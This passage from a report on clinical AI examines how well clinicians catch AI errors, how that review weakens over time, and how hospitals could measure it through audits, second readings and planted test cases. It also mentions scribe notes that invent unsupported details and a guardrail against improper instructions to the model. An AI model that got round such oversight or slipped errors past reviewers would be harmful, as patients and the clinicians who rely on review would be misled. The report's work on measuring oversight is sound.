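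Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, a confident colleague who is wrong would be about as dangerous as a confident program that is wrong, and the problem is how doctors use advice when they are unsure, whatever its source.

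### Whether explanations help

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot an AI tool's errors by giving them something to check. Every clinician saw predictions from a standard AI model in some written cases and from a systematically biased one in others. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about nine points when the biased predictions came with explanations.

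The explanations recovered about two points of accuracy at best. They worked better with the standard model, where predictions plus explanations raised accuracy by more than four points over the clinicians' baseline. A tool's designers could fairly cite that gain as a reason to include explanations, but not as evidence that explanations protect patients when the model is wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez suggests this is because many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and they needn't match how the model reached it. A plausible explanation can then make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the clinician a way to recognize the error.

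A plain warning doesn't seem to be enough either. According to the sonographers' review, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### The results as catch rates and false override rates

The table restates the results as rates where possible. It omits the thyroid trial and the study by Jabbour and colleagues because their results describe changes in accuracy, which aren't enough to calculate the two rates. The sepsis simulation from the previous section is included for comparison. A dash means the result can't be converted into a rate.

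| Study | Task | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors diagnose written cases | 3 of 6 in one group | Roughly 54–62% | About 10% |
| Biro and colleagues | Primary care doctors review draft messages | – | About 33% | – |
| Deployment cited by Chen and colleagues | Clinicians document routine care | 115 harmful recommendations | At most 42% | – |
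| Speech-recognition notes in *For the record* | Reviewers correct dictated notes | 63.6% of notes | About 88% | – |
| Festor and colleagues | Intensive care doctors accept or stop drug doses | – | 83% stopped | 29% stopped |
| Eye-tracking study in Sánchez | 10 readers look for cancers the AI missed | Deliberately high | 39% (71% without AI) | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Radiologists rate mammograms | 12 of 40 | 19.8% | 20.3% |
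| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | As above | 12 of 40 | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | As above | 12 of 40 | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The last column measures different things in different studies. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, it is the share of first-choice diagnoses that were wrong among doctors given unaltered advice, some of whom never looked at it. In the mammography experiment, a reader who chose a neighbouring category on the scale counts as wrong, even if the patient's care would have been the same. The sepsis figures count stopped doses rather than wrong decisions.

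Only the mammography experiment provides all three rates for the formula. With 30% of suggestions wrong, inexperienced readers would leave about 38% of ratings wrong after review, compared with 30% if they accepted every suggestion without review. Very experienced readers would leave about 29% wrong, an improvement that hardly justifies a radiologist's time. Nobody would use a tool that was wrong this often, so these totals don't describe what would happen in a breast clinic. But they show that poor review can be worse than no review with measured rates, as well as with invented ones.

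### Why the rates differ

Comparing rows of the table is risky because the studies differ in many ways. For example, the studies of sepsis doses and draft messages had different reviewers and settings, and differed in how wrong the incorrect outputs were. Comparisons within a single study are safer, but there are few of them.

How often clinicians catch AI errors probably depends a good deal on how much effort checking takes. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, for instance by looking at the spot it has marked on a scan. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors can't save much time without checking less thoroughly. The paper on medical education likewise reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

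Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested directly. It fits the mammography results, though they might at first seem to contradict it. The radiologists in that experiment received a category for the whole scan, not a mark to inspect, and could check it only by reading the scan again.

In the mammography experiment, the most experienced group caught AI errors at more than twice the rate of the least experienced. Experience may also have helped in Copenhagen, where the senior trainees almost never changed their minds. But that reluctance would keep them from following good advice as well as bad, and their biopsy recommendations were no better after they had seen the AI's label than before, give or take a point or two. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is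 more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Assigning review to a hospital's most senior staff might therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. This didn't happen in the mammography experiment, where the most experienced readers were least likely both to miss AI errors and to override correct advice.

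The type of error matters at least as much. A sepsis dose far outside the usual range looks wrong to any intensive care doctor, but when the software fails to mark a cancer, there is no visibly wrong output to notice. Errors are also harder to catch in difficult cases. In a pathology study described in the sonographers' review, an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

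Format also made a small difference. Explanations recovered two points in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, compared with a gap of more than 25 points between novice and expert radiologists. The thyroid trial suggests a more basic requirement, that the output should answer the question the clinician has to decide. The label "biopsy recommended" would have been easier to compare with the operator's own view than "possibly benign".

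### Do experiments contain too many errors?

Defenders of human review reasonably object that AI errors were much more common in most of these studies than they might be with a good clinical tool. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30% of the test cases, and half of the cases for one group in Pakistan contained errors, whereas a good tool might be wrong 1% of the time. Sánchez makes this point about the mammography experiment and concludes that it shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but doesn't measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

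The complaint is right about the total number of errors. If inexperienced readers catch 19.8% of the AI's wrong suggestions, they miss about 2,400 errors per 10,000 cases when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and about 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Applying the first figure to a real clinic with a 1% error rate would overstate the number of missed errors thirtyfold.

The high error rate in these studies probably also inflates the catch rate, though this is less clear. A doctor who sees two absurd recommendations in her first three cases will be suspicious of the rest. On a ward where the tool errs once in a hundred times, she may go weeks without a reason to doubt it, and people seem to rely most on systems that have been right so far. Dratsch and colleagues partly reproduced this with their ten correct suggestions, but ten in a row is a much weaker test than a thousand would be.

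Other features of experiments lower the estimate. Participants have less reason to be careful, because their mistakes can't harm a patient. They can't go to the bedside, phone the family or ask the pharmacist, any of which might expose an error on a real ward. They may also assume that the researchers wouldn't show them nonsense. Planted errors can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether they are more or less obvious than the errors the software makes itself.

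Suspicious reviewers reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, so the false override rates in the last column of the table are probably higher than they would be for a tool that is usually right.

None of these experiments compares the same reviewers at a high and a low error rate, so we can't tell how far these effects cancel out. The deployment cited by Chen and colleagues had a catch rate of at most 42%, well within the laboratory range. This suggests that clinicians are not much more vigilant in practice, but it is only one deployment. Until a hospital has its own figures, it would be prudent to treat a laboratory catch rate for rare errors as a best case.

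Some real tools are also inaccurate, contrary to what the complaint assumes. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. S-Detect was wrong about nearly three nodules in ten. An experiment with 30% wrong outputs is realistic for tools like these. Clinicians using the sepsis model saw alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge from any single false alarm how bad the system was overall.

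### Assistance can improve decisions even when review is weak

The evidence that AI helps clinicians is in some ways stronger than the evidence that it misleads them. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reading workload was 44% lower. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

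MASAI also addressed the worry that readers might miss cancers the AI missed. It counted the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include ones that readers missed, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The difference was too small to show an improvement, but AI support met the trial's test for being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

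Colonoscopy trials have found similar benefits. In one with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI assistance and 40.4% without it. In another, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. These trials also did not count the cancers prevented.

Such results are compatible with a low catch rate. In a hypothetical example, 100 women have breast cancer, and a radiologist working alone would find 74 of the cancers. The software marks 80 and misses 20. She accepts all 80 marks. She would have found ten of the 20 unmarked cancers alone, but she relaxes because the software is there and finds only five. She now detects 85 cancers, 11 more than before, because of the software's correct marks, although her catch rate for its misses is only 25%.

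For open-ended diagnosis the results are less encouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to work through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the doctors with access evidently missed many answers that it could get right. They had to write their own prompts and may have received worse answers than the researchers did, so the gap isn't a false override rate. But it suggests that doctors miss out on good advice as well as accept bad advice.

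Later studies have been somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work that suggests larger benefits when doctors have training or a structured way of working with the model. The paper on medical education describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this means the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without AI.

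A human working with an AI doesn't reliably do better than either alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone, or whichever of the doctors or AI did best alone. That is a demanding comparison, and a hospital with average doctors could still gain from the tool.

MASAI is good evidence that radiologists using the AI system it tested find more cancers than two radiologists without it. It does not support a claim in a hospital's safety case that radiologists will find half of the cancers the system fails to mark. The ten readers in the eye-tracking study found only 39%.

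## Why does review change after a tool is in use?

Experiments on how well clinicians catch AI errors usually observe them for a single session, but a hospital may use the same tool for years. A doctor who reads her first hundred AI drafts line by line may only skim the next thousand. If the hospital measured the share of errors she caught in the first week, its safety case soon relies on an outdated figure.

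### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA has warned that human oversight is a "lifecycle variable" and may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. In the second phase of its AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, several manufacturers counted clinician review among their risk controls. The MHRA asked how anyone could be confident that the review still gave the expected protection once people's habits had changed. It concluded that users may scrutinise a tool less as they get used to it and find it consistently accurate, which makes the remaining errors more likely to get through. It doesn't expect scrutiny to fall to the same extent in every area of medicine.

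In the MHRA's view, a manufacturer that relies on human review to reduce risk should reassess that review when its effectiveness changes, as it would any other control. For example, a manufacturer that learned its alarm had become too quiet to hear on a ward would stop assuming that the alarm reduced risk as much as before. The MHRA also wants monitoring plans to cover the type and severity of errors as well as their number. These findings come from a test programme, and the MHRA states that they are not formal guidance.

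Most of the Airlock's evidence on oversight concerns two products. One is TORTUS, an ambient scribe whose notes clinicians must review before adding them to the patient's record. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), its maker describes running real consultations through a parallel copy of the system, which had no effect on care. Software split each note into chunks and checked whether the transcript, or any background information the clinician had typed in, supported each chunk. The share of supported chunks, called the note's precision, averaged 0.970 with the product's two safety mechanisms off and 0.989 with both on, so about 11 chunks in 1,000 still had no support.

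Precision doesn't count omissions, so a note that left out the patient's chest pain could still score a perfect 1. More importantly for review, the company measured the notes, not the clinicians who read them. Delegates at an Airlock workshop suggested that scrutiny falls as trust grows. This is a reasonable prediction by experts, but nobody tested it on TORTUS users.

The second product, Safe Summarisation, is NHS England's tool for summarising the notes from a hospital stay. It gives the clinician a four-section draft, the source notes and a list of points to check. The clinician can accept each section, send it for editing or have someone rewrite it from scratch. This design is more thoughtful than a single "approve" button, but delegates at a workshop in February 2026 still questioned whether it would work as a safeguard over time. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock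 Simulation Workshop*, they attributed over-reliance to the software, the clinical environment and the pressures of the work rather than blaming individual clinicians. They suggested managing changes in the quality of oversight much as a manufacturer manages changes to its software.

This, too, was expert opinion. NHS England tested Safe Summarisation on synthetic notes, so there were no working habits to observe. It concluded that over-reliance is measurable in principle but that measuring it would take real-world data collected over a long period. Workshop participants discussed review time and edit depth as possible indirect signs. (DeepX AI, the skin triage tool, raised a different question, whether a manufacturer could plan to reduce clinician checks in stages.)

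The Airlock therefore measured the tools but not the reviewers. The evidence that reviewers change comes from elsewhere, and much of it concerns older kinds of automation or tasks without AI.

### Growing trust

Psychologists studied this kind of complacency long before clinical AI. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored it for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing when it failed.

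The constant group included people whose system was constantly poor, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the result. People seem to stop watching a system that behaves predictably. If clinicians respond the same way, users of a mediocre scribe that makes the same sort of note every day could also check its notes less carefully. But the participants were volunteers at a computer for a couple of hours, and a doctor who is legally responsible for a note has better reasons to keep reading it.

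Some of this trust is justified. Suppose a doctor has carefully checked 300 notes and found no serious errors. If one note in 100 contained a serious error and she reliably spotted them, she would have only a 5% chance of finding none. She can reasonably conclude that serious errors occur in fewer than one note in 100.

A clinician who reviews a tool's notes learns about its accuracy only from the errors she notices. Suppose 2% of the notes are wrong and she catches 80% of those errors, so she sees an error in 1.6% of notes. If she relaxes and her catch rate falls to 40%, she will see one in only 0.8%, and the tool will seem to make half as many errors. She then has more reason to relax. She can't tell from her own experience whether the software has improved or her reading has got worse, so somebody else has to check.

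### Rare errors

People also miss things because those things are rare. The best evidence comes from a study of mammograms that involved no AI, so trust in a tool could not have affected the results. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer.

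The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session where cancer was common. The images can't explain the difference, though the radiologists may also have concentrated harder in a session they knew was a study.

This comparison is close to the one missing from the experiments on AI advice, although it involves cancers rather than AI errors. If review of AI outputs works similarly, doctors may catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves, even if their opinion of it stays the same.

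One explanation for this effect is that people who rarely find anything start to need stronger evidence before they report a finding. If so, they should also raise fewer false alarms, so rarity could lower both the false override rate and the catch rate.

### Workload and alert fatigue

Workload also mattered in the flight simulation. Complacency appeared only when volunteers had to steer and manage fuel while they monitored the automation. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people nothing to do but monitor, those people detected failures very well, whether or not the system's reliability was constant.

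A hospital may first try an AI scribe with a few enthusiastic doctors and extra time in each clinic. If the tool saves time, managers will be tempted to add patients, which leaves doctors less time to read each draft. The share of errors that doctors caught during the pilot would then no longer be a reliable estimate of the share they catch in routine use.

Alert fatigue is a related problem, in which clinicians respond to fewer warnings because they receive so many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in the United States. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a consultation. They also accepted fewer when a larger share were repeats for the same patient.

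Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Neither result fits the usual account of tired doctors. At least in these clinics, alert fatigue depended more on how many other alerts came with an alert than on how long it had been in use. If a hospital bought two more alerting tools, its sepsis alert could therefore lose its effect even if nobody changed the sepsis software, and a manufacturer that monitored only its own product wouldn't see the cause.

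These were conventional alerts, and accepting one isn't always the right decision. Most of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so a nurse who doubted all of them would usually have been right. Users of a poor tool therefore learn to ignore its alerts, including the ones that matter.

### Loss of skill

A clinician can stay attentive and still become a worse reviewer if she loses the skill she needs to judge the output. The most often cited study of this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. It took place at four centres in Poland that had begun using software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

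After the software arrived, the centres still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared those from the first three months with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the earlier period and 22.4% of 648 patients in the later one. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

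If the software caused the whole drop, regular use made experienced doctors miss about a fifth of the patients with adenomas whom they would previously have identified. The study can't establish that it did, because it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the software. Anything else that changed at the four centres that winter could have contributed. Critics have pointed to workload, because endoscopists in a hurry find fewer adenomas with or without software, and the study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI.

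Another result suggests that something else changed. In the second period the endoscopists found adenomas in about 25% of patients even when they used the AI, lower than their rate before they had it, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been working faster in all their procedures.

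Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. The endoscopists may have kept the skill but got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something. If so, they might recover after a few sessions without the tool, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. A trainee who has always had the software may never have learned to find adenomas without it.

The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they reviewed its output. This matters for review because an endoscopist can catch a polyp that the software misses only if she can still find polyps herself. The result is a good reason to look for loss of skill in longer and better-controlled studies, but it is too weak to support a specific allowance for that loss in a safety case.

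### The outputs under review change too

The catch rate can also change when the reviewer is as careful as before, because the outputs she reviews are different. TORTUS AI tested how often its notes went beyond documentation, using a second language model to judge whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. About 39% of real-world notes contained at least one such chunk without active guardrails, compared with 20% with both safety mechanisms on.

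Two examples from the company's tests on simulated consultations show errors that a reviewer could miss because they would look ordinary in a medical note. One note stated that the patient had had a desk job with no known exposure to chemicals or asbestos. Nobody had said this, and it could steer a doctor away from a lung disease caused by work. Another note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given.

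A tool with a precision of 0.989 can still produce out-of-scope content in a fifth of its notes, because precision is measured per chunk and out-of-scope content per note. If a note had 20 chunks, and each had a 1.1% chance of being unsupported, about 20% of notes would contain at least one unsupported chunk. The note length here is invented, and real errors probably cluster in consultations with poor audio. A doctor reads whole notes, so the per-note figure is closer to her experience, but it depends on a language model's judgment, and a note counted as out of scope even if only one chunk was affected.

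The drop from 39% to 20% came from running the same consultations with different settings, not from a change over time. It shows how much the reviewer's task depends on settings she can't see. If a manufacturer disabled the guardrails, or an update made them less effective, she could face almost twice as many affected notes on a screen that looked the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the mechanism that removes unsupported content. The mechanism that blocks improper instructions to the model made no significant difference in real use because clinicians rarely gave such instructions.

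Clinicians' habits can affect the notes as well. Precision was higher when they typed in background information, which they did in only 15% of consultations. A doctor who stops doing this as she gets used to the tool may get less accurate notes just as she starts to read them less closely.

A model update can make some errors rarer while making review harder. NHS England replaced the language model in Safe Summarisation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 4.6 Sonnet and ran both on the same synthetic notes. The new summaries were more complete and more concise, but less readable, which the team hadn't expected. The new model tended to include more information, and the language model that scored the summaries rated some of them as tightly packed and poorly organised. A doctor would then have fewer omissions to find, but might need more than her eight minutes to check the information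 included. Nobody tested whether doctors caught more or fewer errors after the switch, and we can't infer this from the old catch rate.

A tool's performance can change with the patients, even if the software stays the same. Octopath, another of the Airlock's products, looks for signs of cancer on tissue slides. Delegates at its workshop considered a model that detected about 91% of what it should on average, with noticeable variation from week to week as the patients changed. That average would meet a 90% target, but the pathologist would have more misses to catch in a bad week.

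### Is less scrutiny always a loss?

The MHRA concluded that the relevant comparison for a tool is current practice in the same field, which is fairer than comparing it with a perfect clinician. Some of the Airlock's experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians in the discussion replied that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. If doctors read their own notes quickly before signing them, an equally accurate draft probably shouldn't need much more review.

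Lighter review can leave fewer errors in a tool's notes if the doctor also stops changing things that were right. In this invented example, a doctor reviews the notes closely at first and more lightly a year later.

| | Close review | Lighter review |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| False override rate | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Errors left in 10,000 notes if the AI gets 1% wrong | 119 | 80 |
| Errors left in 10,000 notes if the AI gets 5% wrong | 276 | 319 |

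With the more accurate tool, she misses 20 more of its errors but introduces about 59 fewer of her own. She also saves time to spend with patients. A hospital that saw only the fall in her catch rate would try to correct it, even though fewer errors remain overall.

This argument needs better figures than those from the Airlock. The clinicians' 99% was an impression of their own work, not a measurement, and may not refer to the same thing as TORTUS's precision. A hospital would have to measure errors in notes that its own doctors write by hand. It would also have to account for severity. The experts wanted to combine severity with frequency, though clinicians warned that an error's severity often becomes clear only afterwards.

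At these rates, the lighter review is also better only while the tool gets fewer than about 2.9% of notes wrong. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the doctor would do better to return to close review, but she would be less likely to notice that she needed to, because she now catches only two in five of the tool's mistakes.

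## How can review be measured in routine care?

A doctor can't tell from her own experience whether she has started to miss more of an AI tool's errors, so the hospital has to measure her review. Software logs are easy to collect but give little evidence of how well doctors catch errors. To measure the share they catch, the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong, so it needs either experts to check the outputs or test cases with planted errors.

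Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks across many cases and changes the tool, the task or the organisation. Measuring review belongs to systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is hard to measure from a log that only records clicks.

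### Review time and edit depth

The software can log how long a doctor keeps an output open before she approves it, and how much of the text she changes. The MHRA treats both as possible indirect signs of how closely clinicians engage with an output. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop on Safe Summarisation also suggested watching for a fall in the feedback clinicians send, but warned that many other things influence clinicians' behaviour.

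Very short review times are the most informative. A doctor who approves a 600-word discharge summary after four seconds hasn't read it. A long review time proves much less, since she may have taken a phone call with the draft open. If her average review time falls from six minutes to three, she may be skimming, or she may have learned where the tool goes wrong and started checking those parts first.

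Edit depth is even harder to interpret. Correcting 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character but may prevent an overdose, while turning three paragraphs into bullet points changes half the text without correcting anything. Editing also declines when the supplier improves the tool.

Both signals become less reliable if managers turn them into targets, because doctors can leave a draft open or change a few words without reviewing it. They are more useful for deciding where to investigate. If one ward approves most of its summaries in a burst at six in the evening, someone should find out why.

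Hospitals can also monitor the tool itself. An MHRA report from the Airlock's pilot phase describes FAMOS, a real-time dashboard from Newton's Tree that tracks AI products' outputs and other measures. A sudden rise in positive scans can indicate that the reviewer's task has changed, but it doesn't show how well she is handling the change.

### The override rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that clinicians reject or change. It looks like a measure of errors caught, and hospitals can get it from the log. It combines the AI error rate (*e*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false override rate (*f*), the same three quantities that determine the errors left after review:

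override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

The formula assumes that a doctor overrides every error she catches, and it leaves out justified departures from the tool's advice, such as when a patient refuses the drug. Even with these simplifications, very different situations produce the same override rate. In the invented example below, the rate falls by the same amount for opposite reasons.

| | At the start | The tool improves | Review gets worse |
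|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Override rate** | **1.3%** | **0.9%** | **0.9%** |
| Errors left in 10,000 decisions | about 70 | about 60 | about 110 |

A manager who sees the override rate drop from 1.3% to 0.9% can't tell whether patients are slightly safer or much less safe. Asking doctors to record a reason for each override would separate justified overrides from the rest, but it wouldn't reveal the errors they missed, because those are among the outputs they accepted without recording a reason.

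The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises British radiology and oncology departments to track how often the AI and the human disagree and to assess the clinical impact. Assessing the impact is essential. The guidance also advises departments to check whether all users use the AI as clinically intended. In an earlier draft, the College asked more directly whether staff over-rely on the AI or disregard it. Counting disagreements will identify a radiologist who disregards the tool much sooner than one who over-relies on it and so nearly always agrees with it.

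### Decisions before and after the AI output

Li and Wang recommend recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the clinician's final decision, then examining both the useful corrections and the changes from correct to incorrect. The Copenhagen thyroid trial did this with 20 operators, and a hospital could do it routinely.

Suppose radiologists record 500 decisions this way and switch to the AI's answer in 30 of them. Later results show that 18 of the switches were from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. An override log would record all 30 only as cases in which the radiologist agreed with the AI.

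This method adds little work when the software is used as a second reader, because the radiologist already forms her own view first and only has to enter it before the marks appear. It is impractical for discharge summaries, because the doctor would have to write her own summary before seeing the draft. It also doesn't suit sepsis alerts, because the nurse may not have been thinking about that patient.

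Recording a radiologist's answer before she sees the AI's can also change the judgment being measured. She may think harder than she otherwise would, and then defend her answer. Or she may enter something careless because she knows the AI's answer comes next, which makes the tool look more helpful than it is. If she and the tool independently make the same mistake, the record shows no disagreement and no change in her answer. In every case, somebody still has to establish which decision was right.

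### Expert audit of a random sample

In an expert audit, the hospital draws cases at random, and a senior clinician decides for each one whether the AI output was wrong and whether the final decision was wrong. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Price, who wants medical AI to depend less on overextended clinicians. Under this proposal, experts would spot-check products or audit random samples after the products go on sale. Price wants to check the programs, but the same sample can also measure the reviewers if the auditor receives both the original output and the final decision. The auditor should judge the output before seeing the final decision, because knowing that a colleague approved the output could influence the verdict.

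An audit needs a reference standard, meaning an answer to compare the output with. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but also allows the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. The report may be good enough for a rough check of the software, but it can't be used to measure how often the radiologist who wrote it catches the software's errors. If she accepted a wrong output, her report contains the same error, so the auditor counts the output as right. Her catch rate would be 100% regardless of how carefully she reviewed the outputs.

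Pathology has a different weakness, since it covers only patients who have a biopsy or an operation. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a cancer, there may be no tissue to examine, and the error may not surface for a year or more. Li and Wang therefore want hospitals to follow up thyroid patients who didn't have surgery as well as those who did.

Auditing only the outputs that look doubtful saves time but can miss confident errors. Bao and colleagues tested their emergency diagnosis system on 546 admissions, and it was right 98.5% of the time in the half where it was most confident. The four wrong diagnoses in that half each traced back to a single imaging report. An audit of low-confidence cases would have missed all four. Reviewers might have missed them too, since Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that a model's stated certainty strongly influences clinicians.

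A second AI system could flag suspicious outputs for the experts to read. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop saw practical value in this, but pointed out that the checking model may share blind spots with the one it checks. A hospital that uses such a filter should still select some cases at random for the experts to read.

### How many cases an audit needs

The main cost of an audit comes from the rarity of errors, because an auditor has to read a great many correct outputs to find enough wrong ones. For a catch rate *c* and a margin of *d* either side, the number of AI errors needed at 95% confidence is roughly:

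n = 1.96² × c(1 − c)/d²

With a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 62 errors. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the auditor has to read about 3,100 cases to find them.

| AI error rate | Cases for a margin of 10 points | Cases for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 24,600 |
| 0.5% | 12,400 | 49,200 |

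At ten minutes a case, auditing 3,100 cases takes more than 500 hours of a senior clinician's time. The better the tool, the more clinician time it takes to find out whether anyone is still checking its output. If the audit takes a year, the supplier may well update the software before it ends.

A more affordable audit of 300 cases would contain about six errors. If doctors had caught five of them, the hospital could report a catch rate of 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Small audits are still worth doing because they show what kinds of errors the tool makes. They also give a better estimate of the false override rate than of the catch rate, since nearly every case is an opportunity for a false override. If the audit of 3,100 cases found a false override rate of 0.5%, the range for the true rate would be roughly 0.25% to 0.75%.

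### Blinded second reading

The hospital can also have a second clinician review the same outputs without seeing the first one's corrections. Suppose the first clinician corrects 40 errors in a batch of drafts, the second corrects 50, and 32 of those errors are the same. The first clinician caught 32 of the 50 errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 64%. The estimated total for the batch is then about 62 errors (40 × 50/32), of which the two clinicians together found 58. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch.

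The calculation is correct only if the two doctors miss errors independently, and they probably don't. Both will miss an outdated blood result that looks normal, so the error is never counted and the estimated catch rate comes out too high. If the second doctor works without the AI output, the tool at least can't mislead them both.

A second reading doubles the reviewing time for every case in the sample. Screening programmes where two people read each mammogram already do second readings, though these are blinded only if the second reader can't see the first reader's verdict. When the two disagree, a third person has to decide who was right, and even that may not settle the question. The two clinicians in *OmitEHR*, for example, often disagreed about which omissions mattered.

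### Planted cases at airports

With planted cases, nobody has to search for errors, because whoever planted them knows the answer. The idea is older than clinical AI. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces its principles to discussions of radar monitors and industrial inspection that Broadbent cited in 1964. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Orrd, 2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was starting to show fake threats to baggage screeners, now that ordinary computers could produce the images. In the United Kingdom, planted images are now a regulated part of cabin baggage screening, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by the supplier QinetiQ.

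The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added picture; if it wasn't, staff search the bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed four years of data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images (a typical difference between screeners) had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

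So planted cases can show who is better at the task and whether a group is improving, but they are less useful for estimating how many real threats get through. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than among the planted images, probably because some of those images were too easy. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that images that look artificial could undermine the method.

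Detection also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. Each of the two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. In an earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library that represents the items screeners need to find.

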